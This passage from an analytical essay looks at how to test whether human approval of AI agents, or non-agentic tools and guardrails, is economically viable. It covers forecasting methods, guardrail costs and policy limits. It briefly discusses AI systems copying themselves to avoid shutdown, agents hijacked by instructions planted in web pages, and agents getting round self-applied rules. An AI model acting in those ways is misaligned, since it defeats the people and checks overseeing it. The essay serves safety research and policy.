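To score Branwen's expectation, we have to choose one field and make several arbitrary decisions. The table gives a scorable version for companies that use AI to process suppliers' invoices.

| Part | What the two sides write down |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of invoices that the AI pays without a person approving the payment or the plan, at companies where no law requires approval and the AI makes no more errors than an experienced clerk |
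| Threshold | More than half of invoices, at more than half of the companies |
| Date | The last quarter of 2028 |
| Source | Payment records from 40 companies, drawn at random in 2027 |
| Judge | An accountant whom both sides choose and whose ruling is final |
| Probabilities | The critic of restraint says 80%, the defender 40% |

The condition about errors replaces "unless they're considerably worse". Without that condition, a critic who lost could blame bad agents, and a defender who lost could say the companies had been reckless. The two sides should also agree on when to cancel the question. For instance, if only 12 of the 40 companies hand over their records, the result would mostly reflect which companies were willing to share them, and it shouldn't count for or against either side.

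Gartner's forecasts include neither definitions nor probabilities. Once the date passes, each forecast can be marked right or wrong, but without a probability, a forecaster who was nearly certain would get the same mark as one who was guessing.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual way of marking probabilities in 1950. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a stated probability p is then

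(p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If most of the companies let the AI pay their invoices, the critic's forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and the defender's forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If they don't, the critic scores 0.64 and the defender 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions has done worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

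The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term comes from luck, so no forecaster can avoid it. The rest of the expected score is zero only if the forecaster states the true chance. If a forecaster correctly believes the chance is 70% but announces 95% to sound convincing, their expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27.

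A few questions are not enough to rank two people. Suppose several independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, and the critic predicts 80% for each while the defender predicts 40%. After six questions, the defender has about a one in ten chance of having the better average score. After 20 questions, the chance is about one in 100. Questions that depend on the same event, such as several that all depend on one new model, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

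A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned web guide and a weak source, reports that superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later happened. A forecast of 9.7% for something that happens scores 0.82. This is a reason to be careful with the superforecasters' 90% for incentives, though they underestimated AI on the benchmarks.

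### Choosing questions with an opponent

If critics and defenders write their questions separately, each side will tend to pick measures that suit it. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design the test together and agree beforehand on how to read the result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) recommends this because scientists rarely have to resolve contradictions with their rivals, and because analysts can derive opposite results from the same data. The second problem already appears in the dispute about restraint, since the loss from restraint in Demirer and colleagues' records looks large when measured in commits and small when measured in releases.

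The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

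Their main job was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were not persuaded by theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one.

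*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) found that the discussion changed people's estimates very little. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%, and many said the arguments were not the reason. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the small change. The participants also didn't expect the answers to their questions to change their views much. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the best questions would close the 22.7-point gap between the groups by 1.2 points, or about 5%. If each further question closed 5% of what remained, halving the gap would take 14 questions, and more if the answers were related.

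Such small numbers have a logical explanation. Consistent people can't expect their own view to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should move it now. They can expect an answer to bring an opponent closer only if the two disagree about what the answer will be. Opponents who make nearly the same predictions for 2030 will therefore still be far apart in 2030, however carefully they score themselves.

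The dispute about restraint should be easier to settle. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the near-term economic effects of AI were poor cruxes for the risk of catastrophe, since both groups could accept almost any answer without changing their view of the risk. But whether restraint is economically viable is a question about near-term economic effects. A trial in 2028 that measures the cost of approval would directly test part of what the two sides disagree about, whereas the answer to a question about 2030 is only weak evidence about the risk by 2100. This assumes that critics and defenders of restraint predict different results for the trial. If they predict the same results, they disagree about something else, such as how safe agents are.

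The Forecasting Research Institute also measured how informative each question was to each person. Its published code, *adversarial collab*, includes the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. If that happened, her estimate would still be 3%, so the question is uninformative for her, although the attack would obviously matter. Similarly, many people in the tool debate may follow spending on AI agents closely even though no figure would change their minds.

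### Six proposed predictions

The forecasts below are proposals that nobody has registered. Each side would choose one member of a three-person panel to judge them, and those two members would choose the third. If a trial never happens or a source stops publishing, the panel would cancel the question.

1. By 31 December 2027, a randomised trial at three or more software companies finds that approving the AI's plan reduces finished output by less than a tenth, compared with the same model under automatic checks alone. Finished output means changes that customers are using and that still work after 90 days, for a fixed budget of computation and staff.
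2. On 31 December 2028, at least half of 40 randomly chosen companies that use AI to negotiate contracts worth over $50,000 still have a person approve each one. No law requires them to, and the AI makes no more errors than an experienced lawyer.
3. By 31 December 2029, a predictor trained without outcome rewards scores within 5% of the best agent trained with the same amount of computation. An independent evaluator tests both on forecasting and on research tasks, and both may use the same external tools through a scaffold.
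4. The two sides list ten laws that, on 1 January 2027, require a person to approve a decision AI could make. At least eight of them still do so on 31 December 2029.
5. During 2029, auditors slip bad proposals into the work of 200 reviewers whose approval one of those laws requires. The reviewers reject at least half of them.
6. In every month from July to December 2028, agent tasks and coding make up more than half of all requests on OpenRouter.

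The table gives an illustrative probability of "yes" for each proposal under each of the four hypotheses about restraint. The last column lists a pair of hypotheses that the proposal could help distinguish, with the likelihood ratio for a "yes".

| Proposal | Cheap everywhere | Cheap in some fields | Needs a shared rule | Fails even under a rule | Pair and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan approval in software | 90% | 50% | 20% | 20% | Cheap everywhere against needs a rule: 4.5 |
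| 2. Voluntary approval of contracts | 80% | 70% | 10% | 10% | Cheap in some fields against needs a rule: 7 |
| 3. Predictor without outcome rewards | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% | Cheap everywhere against needs a rule: 1.7 |
| 4. Approval laws still in force | 85% | 80% | 80% | 60% | Needs a rule against fails under one: 1.3 |
| 5. Reviewers reject bad proposals | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% | Needs a rule against fails under one: 10 |
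| 6. Agents in most requests | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% | Cheap everywhere against needs a rule: 1.1, for a "no" 2 |

The proposal about contracts is probably the most useful, because it can distinguish restraint that people choose from restraint that they merely obey.

Legislators may leave a law on the books because everyone ignores it, so its survival is weak evidence that restraint has lasted. The fifth proposal therefore tests whether the reviewers are still reading. Its threshold of half is demanding, since Anthropic's paid testers refused far fewer than half of the dangerous commands they saw. A "no" would therefore be much less informative than a "yes", with a ratio of only 1.9 in favour of the hypothesis that rules fail.

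The predictor does little to distinguish the four hypotheses, which concern human approval rather than how developers train a model. It tests whether an approach like Scientist AI can compete at all. The 5% margin matters for this test. The research tasks matter too, because a predictor that matched agents only at forecasting would be little evidence against Branwen's claim about learning through action.

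Readers can get a personal forecast from the table by weighting each column by how probable its hypothesis seems to them. For example, a defender of restraint might give the four hypotheses 30%, 50%, 15% and 5%, in the table's order, and a critic might give them 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. On contracts, the defender would then forecast 61% and the critic about 22%. If most companies keep approving them, the defender scores 0.15 and the critic 0.60. If not, the defender scores 0.37 and the critic 0.05. On the share of requests, the defender would forecast 84% and the critic 89%, so their scores will be nearly the same whatever happens.

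The Brier score can also measure how much answering a question would improve a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is certain that restraint either costs little in some fields or depends on a shared rule, and thinks the two equally likely. Their forecast of which is true would score 0.25 today and zero if they knew the answer. Learning the answer to the question about contracts would lower their expected score to 0.16, which is 38% of the improvement they would get from knowing which is true. Learning the answer to the question about OpenRouter would give them 0.6% of that improvement. These percentages depend on invented probabilities, but the gap between them is large enough to remain even if those probabilities changed considerably.

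The prediction about OpenRouter is still worth registering. Agents will probably account for more than half of requests under any of the four hypotheses, and when they do, someone will claim that limits on agency have failed. A defender of those limits who had already published the 84% forecast could point out that the result was expected.

The answers are more informative together. Suppose someone initially gives each hypothesis a 25% probability. Companies then stop approving contracts once they are free to stop, but legally required reviewers still reject most of the planted proposals. If the two results are independent given each hypothesis, the probability that restraint needs a shared rule rises to 60%, and the probability that it fails even under a rule drops to 6%.

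### How predictions go wrong

Forecasters can agree on the wording of a prediction and mean different things by it. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software. Seventy-five percent said their organisations were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites a later survey in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents. A 2024 prediction that most companies would soon "have agents" could be scored as correct using the first survey but would be wrong using the second. Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting an observable event, such as a payment that no person approved, and leaving the word "agent" out of the question where possible.

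Vendors can influence many of the usual measures. A company that sells agents can relabel a chatbot, add a trivial agent to every application, or design its agent to use more tokens for the same job. A company that sells limited agents can keep an approval step that users click through without reading. Splitting one software change into three would triple the count, so the first proposal counts only what customers use. It should also fix the size of the tasks beforehand. Random samples and planted errors are harder to manipulate than totals published by vendors, because the vendor doesn't know which cases the judge will examine.

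Before publishing a prediction, both sides should look up the latest value, because the prediction may already have come true. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens passed half in April 2026, so a forecast that it would do so by 2028 would now earn a nearly perfect score without any insight. Both sides should also work out what they would predict by simply extending the recent trend. A forecaster who cannot beat that prediction has not shown any understanding of why people choose agents.

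Laws can also change in ways that a yes-or-no question misses. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026). A prediction that companies would be complying by mid-2027 would fail, even though nobody had repealed the law. The proposal about ten laws avoids this problem by including only laws already in force, but it still needs a rule for when a legislature suspends a law for a year or exempts small firms. A sensible rule would count a law as kept only if it still covers at least nine tenths of the decisions it covered at the start.

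A forecast can also alter what it predicts. Gartner accompanied its warning about cancelled projects with advice to pursue agents only where they offered clear value. Teo used the warning in 2026 to urge companies to test their systems and keep people where judgment matters. In Japan, DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) presented it along with a Gartner analyst's suggestions for avoiding cancellation. If fewer than 40% of projects are cancelled, Gartner may have been too pessimistic, or companies may have acted on the warning. The forecast could also increase cancellations, since a manager who wants to close a struggling project can now cite it.

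This problem is especially acute for the fifth proposal, because reviewers who hear that auditors will plant bad proposals in 2029 will read unusually carefully that year. The auditors should keep the workplaces and dates secret and spread the test over the whole year. To prove that they settled the details beforehand, the two sides can publish a cryptographic hash of the written details before the audit and release the text when it is over. The hash is a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word.

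## Revising safety strategies when the evidence is mixed

Funders and governments have to choose safety strategies before most of these predictions can be checked, and the evidence so far is mixed. Agents have taken over much of programming, while people still make the final decision in most of medicine. Such findings can be quite informative for comparing four hypotheses, even though they seem to cancel out if the only question is whether restraint works.

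### Why mixed findings can favour one hypothesis

Suppose an observer gives each of the four hypotheses a 25% probability, then learns that agents have won in software and that humans still make decisions in medicine. The table gives an illustrative probability of each finding under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis about restraint | Agents win in software | Human decision persists in medicine | Both | Updated probability |
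|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap everywhere | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Cheap in some fields | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Needs a shared rule | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Fails even under a rule | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 9% |

Each figure for both findings is the product of the two figures before it, which assumes that the findings are independent under each hypothesis. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 1.1, gives the updated probability.

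The probability that restraint is cheap in some fields more than doubles, because this hypothesis makes both findings likely. The software finding by itself would have left three hypotheses almost level, at 30% to 32% each, and the medical finding by itself would have put "cheap everywhere" slightly ahead. Together they favour "cheap in some fields" over either extreme by a factor of six.

An observer who asked only whether restraint is viable without a rule would have seen a much smaller change. The probability that it is viable rises from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which counts as ambiguous.

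The findings also only weakly distinguish between the two middle hypotheses. The 0.4 in the table reflects uncertainty about whether the law protects the doctor's role. If the observer finds that it does, the figure should rise to about 0.75, and the two hypotheses end up at 44% and 41%.

Agents may also reach medicine later than software. Someone who thinks restraint fails even under a rule could therefore assign a probability of 0.5, instead of 0.125, to doctors still making the decisions for now. The updated probability of that hypothesis would then be 29%, and that of "cheap in some fields" would be 43%. Doctors still making the decisions would be stronger evidence once good agents had been legal in medicine for several years.

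### What each strategy needs

Safety strategies that involve restraint depend on different hypotheses, so the same evidence can weaken one and leave another untouched.

| Strategy | Hypotheses it can work under | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A non-agentic system that replaces agents | Cheap everywhere, or cheap in some fields if sold only there | A predictor without goals that comes close to agents in quality and price |
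| A non-agentic guardrail that checks agents | Any, if it costs too little for users to bother removing it | Accuracy, speed and a low price |
| A non-agentic research aid | Any | Scientists who learn more from it than from an agent |
| Human approval in selected fields | Cheap everywhere or cheap in some fields | A good choice of fields |
| Restraint by law or agreement | Any except "fails even under a rule" | Governments that adopt the rule and enforce it |

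Replacing agents is the most demanding strategy. It can work across the whole economy only if restraint is cheap everywhere, which has a probability of only 9% after the mixed findings. The probability that restraint is cheap in a field like medicine is 64%, the total for the first two hypotheses. Even there, customers have to want the predictor as well as the approval step. A hospital could require a doctor to make the decision and still buy its advice from a conventional model.

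The viability of a research aid depends much less on how the dispute is settled, because scientists already choose which ideas to test. Where laboratory work is slow, handing that choice to an agent saves little time. In mathematics and programming, where a system can check its own ideas in seconds, a research aid that waits for a person to choose would be less able to compete with agents.

The same 64% supports keeping approval in selected fields, but choosing the fields is difficult. Someone following this strategy might pay for better review in contract negotiation, where decisions can wait, and leave routine code to automatic checks.

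### Why a guardrail survives the success of agents

A guardrail automatically checks an agent's planned actions and blocks those that look too dangerous. It doesn't compete with agents for customers, and demand for it should grow as agents spread. A finding that agents beat tools everywhere would therefore ruin the first strategy in the table but might help the second. However, a guardrail also restrains agents, so it has a cost too.

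*StepGuard* (2026) measures the time taken by a separate model that inspects every call an agent makes to other software. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, each check took 0.6 seconds and a task needed an average of 4.22 checks. Checking took 7.24% of the total time, below the one-tenth threshold for "cheap". Two rival guards took about 50% longer per check, which would bring their share to between 10% and 11%.

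These shares will grow if agents speed up and guards do not. Scientist AI might also start out slower than the guards in these tests, because it makes two estimates for each decision and may weigh several explanations for each estimate. Checks would take 44% of the time if the agent worked ten times as fast, or if each check took ten times as long. The formula for slow human approval also applies to slow software, although developers can speed up a guard in ways that they can't speed up a person.

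Developers can save time by checking an agent less often. The guardrail described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) acts just before the agent's final reply, because a check after every call would noticeably slow the agent. It can then withhold the reply, but it can't reverse a payment the agent made earlier in the job.

Another way to save money is to have the agent check itself. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on rules, learned from a coding agent's past failures, that developers add to the agent's instructions. The rules cut abnormal runs by 61.4%, while raising the average cost of a run only from $0.158 to $0.162 and its duration by 3.9%. But the agent has to apply the rules to its own behaviour, so they would be little protection against an agent that was trying to get round them.

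Accuracy may be harder to achieve than speed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the guardrail catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. The guardrail would stop nine dangerous actions and about 100 safe ones. At five minutes each, reviewing the blocked actions would take a person about nine hours a day. A guardrail with too many false alarms therefore brings back the slow human step.

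Long jobs make this worse. Bengio and colleagues note that outputs which are acceptable one at a time could add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose their guardrail allows any action that adds less than 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and the additions simply accumulate. Over 40 actions they could reach almost 4, which multiplies the odds of harm by up to 55 and turns a 1 in 1,000 chance into about 1 in 19. To keep the total below A over n actions, the limit for each action has to be about

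A/n

An agent that works ten times as long needs a limit ten times as strict, which causes more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the agent's outputs, but leave the details to future work.

Agents also read web pages and files written by strangers, and some of these contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Scientist AI's training data would label such text as something somebody wrote, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to give the system some resistance to hijacking. They don't claim it would stop every attack, and nobody has tested the idea on a finished system.

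Any new guardrail also has to outperform the existing ones. Anthropic's automatic check already blocks 89% of planted dangerous commands. Iulian Serban, LawZero's research director, argues in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that an honest predictor would judge other systems' actions more accurately. A direct comparison could test both on the same planted commands at the same false-alarm rate.

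A successful guardrail would make it easier for companies to drop human approval. If a guardrail caught nine tenths of the online shop's expensive mistakes before they reached the reviewer, the reviewer would be worth paying only if such mistakes were ten times as common. Funders who support both strategies should expect progress on guardrails to weaken the case for approval steps.

### A rule for switching strategies

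A funder can combine these considerations by comparing expected values. Suppose a non-agentic substitute for agents is worth 10 if restraint is viable in its market and nothing otherwise, while a guardrail is worth 5 either way. These units are arbitrary, but could represent the risk each strategy removes per dollar. If p is the probability that restraint is viable, the substitute is worth 10p on average, so the funder should prefer it when p is above 50% and switch to the guardrail when p falls below that.

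After the mixed findings, the rule gives different results in different fields. In software, where customers have already chosen agents, p is at most 9%, the probability of "cheap everywhere", so the substitute is worth at most 0.9. In medicine, p is 64% and the substitute is worth 6.4. That figure assumes that goal-free training will produce a predictor customers would accept. If the chance of that is only 50%, the value falls to 3.2. LawZero's guardrail would depend on the same training, but other developers could build a guardrail from an ordinary model.

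The switching point is the guardrail's value divided by the substitute's, so disagreements about value matter as much as disagreements about evidence. Someone who thinks a successful substitute is worth 20 should prefer it whenever its chance of success is above 25%. Letting the guardrail's value vary makes less difference. If the guardrail is worth 6 when agents win, because there are more agents to check, and 3 when restraint is viable, the switching point moves only from 50% to 46%.

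### Waiting for a test

At a probability of 50% the two strategies are worth the same, and the funder might prefer to wait for better evidence. The matched trial of approval steps, for instance, had a 0.6 probability of finding small costs in every field if restraint was viable and a 0.05 probability if it wasn't. The funder would choose the substitute after that result and the guardrail after any other, which has a probability of 0.675. The expected value of waiting is

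0.5 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.675 × 5 = 6.4

This is 1.4 more than either strategy is worth without the trial, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay destroys less than about 22% of the value, or roughly 11% a year for a two-year trial. AI has been changing fast enough that a two-year delay could easily destroy more than that.

The trial is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A funder who starts out 90% confident would still be 79% confident after a disappointing result, and would choose the substitute anyway. With these figures, the trial has value only for people who start between about 8% and 70%, and waiting for it would just delay anyone else's decision.

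Irreversible choices need stronger evidence. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and a health service that stops training radiologists would need years to replace them. Suppose a funder could start with the guardrail and move to the substitute later, which would reduce the payoff by 1, but could never leave the substitute. If the funder learns whether restraint is viable before deciding whether to move, starting with the guardrail is worth 9 when restraint is viable and 5 when it isn't, or 5 + 4p on average. Committing to the substitute from the start is still worth 10p, so it is the better choice only when p is above 83%, instead of 50%.

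The same reasoning applies to removing restraint. A company that drops an approval step can usually restore it, but not if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the reviews. It could keep a few reviewers working on a random sample of jobs, which would preserve their skills and show how many errors the automatic check was missing.

Some people would reject this kind of calculation when the possible loss is a catastrophe. Bengio writes in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would also rule out Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues argue that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is tiny, not that it is zero. A more workable version would assign catastrophe an enormous loss. Small differences in how much each strategy reduces the risk would then outweigh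 almost any difference in output or price.

### What LawZero plans to do

LawZero's July 2026 announcement names two uses for Scientist AI, as a guardrail on other AI systems and as a research aid that proposes hypotheses and estimates their probability. LawZero's account of one of its grants adds a third aim, understanding the risks of AI. According to Be Giant, the guardrail comes first and would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

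None of these uses depends on tools replacing agents, so they are a sensible choice for an organisation that expects agents to keep spreading, whatever it thinks of them. LawZero is also working on agentic systems built around the predictor. It could try to offer these as a safer option if customers insist on agents, but its safety argument does not yet cover them.

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would jointly provide up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025, up from US$30 million at its launch, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).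 Be Giant's figure of $40 million for the launch is probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. Bengio writes in the open letter that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

Public money lets LawZero develop a predictor before anyone is willing to buy it. But the grant could support LawZero for years whether or not restraint is economically viable, so LawZero's survival is very weak evidence that it is. Sales of the guardrail to companies that could have used a free alternative would be much better evidence.

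The grant is also weak evidence that the two governments expect restraint to succeed, since they had other reasons to fund it. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, alongside plans to reduce dependence on foreign technology. When the grant came, Canada's AI minister said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

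### Limits by law or agreement

Governments can limit an AI system's agency, meaning what it may decide or do by itself, however capable it is. They can also limit its capability, even if it only answers questions.

Several existing rules limit AI agency in particular decisions. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, although consent, a contract or another law can override it. The EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These rules apply only where a mistake would be especially serious, so they suit a world where limits on AI agency are economically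 viable only in some fields.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a broader limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. This would limit both agency and capability, since it would still allow weak agents that plan over long periods and powerful systems that don't. Bengio, a co-author, has also joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. That ban would limit capability, whether the superintelligence is a tool or an agent.

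A limit on capability could make approval steps easier to keep. As AI works faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time for a job, so a limit that kept AI from getting much faster would also keep the pressure to drop approval from growing. But the limit would not help preserve approval for models below it, which might include many current agents.

Limits on capability are probably also easier to enforce than limits on agency. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, whereas a short program can turn a tool into an agent on a customer's own computer. To enforce a general limit on agency, inspectors would have to examine how millions of customers used their models. Limits on particular decisions are more practical, because a hospital or bank already has to keep records of who approved what.

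Given the mixed findings, a binding rule would have a 91% probability of lasting, but that figure assumes governments adopt one. If the chance of adoption were 20%, the strategy would have about an 18% chance of success. Bengio thinks governance and a different way of training models could together correct agents' misbehaviour, but he writes in the open letter that governments are not on track to regulate enough in time.

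His historical comparison is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place nuclear weapons under international control. It failed within a year because, he says, neither side would leave the race first. The plan never took effect, so its failure shows how hard it can be to agree on a rule, but not whether companies would get round a rule that governments had agreed on. Funders who favour legal limits need separate evidence on both questions. Experiments on the cost of approval can help only indirectly, by showing legislators how much a rule would cost.

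### Deciding in advance when to give up

Critics could object that Scientist AI has so many possible uses that its supporters could describe any result as a reason to continue. If tools compete well with agents, supporters could present it as a tool. If agents outcompete tools, supporters could present it as a guardrail, and if nobody buys the guardrail, as a research aid.

Critics who raise this objection confuse a strategy with a hypothesis. A strategy that works under several hypotheses is a good one, and Bengio and colleagues included the guardrail from the start, in their original proposal of February 2025. But each use rests on claims that could be false. Its supporters can answer the critics by stating in advance which results would make them abandon it.

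Bengio and colleagues propose a partial test of their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. They would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by how well they fit the data, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim for that group, but finding none would not prove it.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why proof is so difficult. A guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is an illustration, and the paper's proof doesn't assume independence. If a single misconception about depression caused all the errors, the share could be as high as one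 in 100.

No experiment could confirm a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but a small one could refute much weaker claims. If only one predictor in a million were dangerous, testers who examined 100 at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any, so one confirmed case would be strong evidence against that estimate. If they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many dangerous predictors would count as "many", so a usable condition for giving up the strategy would have to specify a number.

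The table suggests conditions for all five strategies. The thresholds and dates are illustrative, and nobody has adopted them.

| Strategy | Supporters would give it up, or cut it back sharply, if |
|---|---|
| Substitute for agents | By the end of 2029, predictors without goals have fallen further behind the best agents in two successive generations |
| Guardrail | By the end of 2028, it blocks no more planted dangerous actions than ordinary checks with the same rate of false alarms, or takes over a tenth of the agent's time |
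| Research aid | In a randomised trial, scientists who use it confirm no more new findings than scientists who use a conventional AI model |
| Approval in selected fields | In three of five fields named beforehand, most companies drop approval within two years of being free to use reliable agents |
| Law or agreement | For two years running, reviewers whose approval the law requires reject fewer than a fifth of planted bad proposals |

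A condition should allow for ordinary failures. One disappointing prototype in 2027 would be weak evidence against goal-free training, so the condition for the substitute requires a gap that widens over two generations.

The conditions also apply to each use separately. If LawZero's guardrail turned out to be no better than Anthropic's, LawZero could stop selling it and continue with the research aid, provided the research aid had not failed its own test. But LawZero could not fairly count the failed guardrail as a successful research project later.

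People who work on a strategy are poorly placed to decide when it has failed, because they would lose their jobs or funding if they said it had. Canada and Germany could avoid this problem by paying in stages and having an outside evaluator check the conditions before each payment. Companies that sell agents could accept similar terms, for example by agreeing to restore human approval in any product whose automatic check missed more than a stated share of dangerous actions planted to test it.
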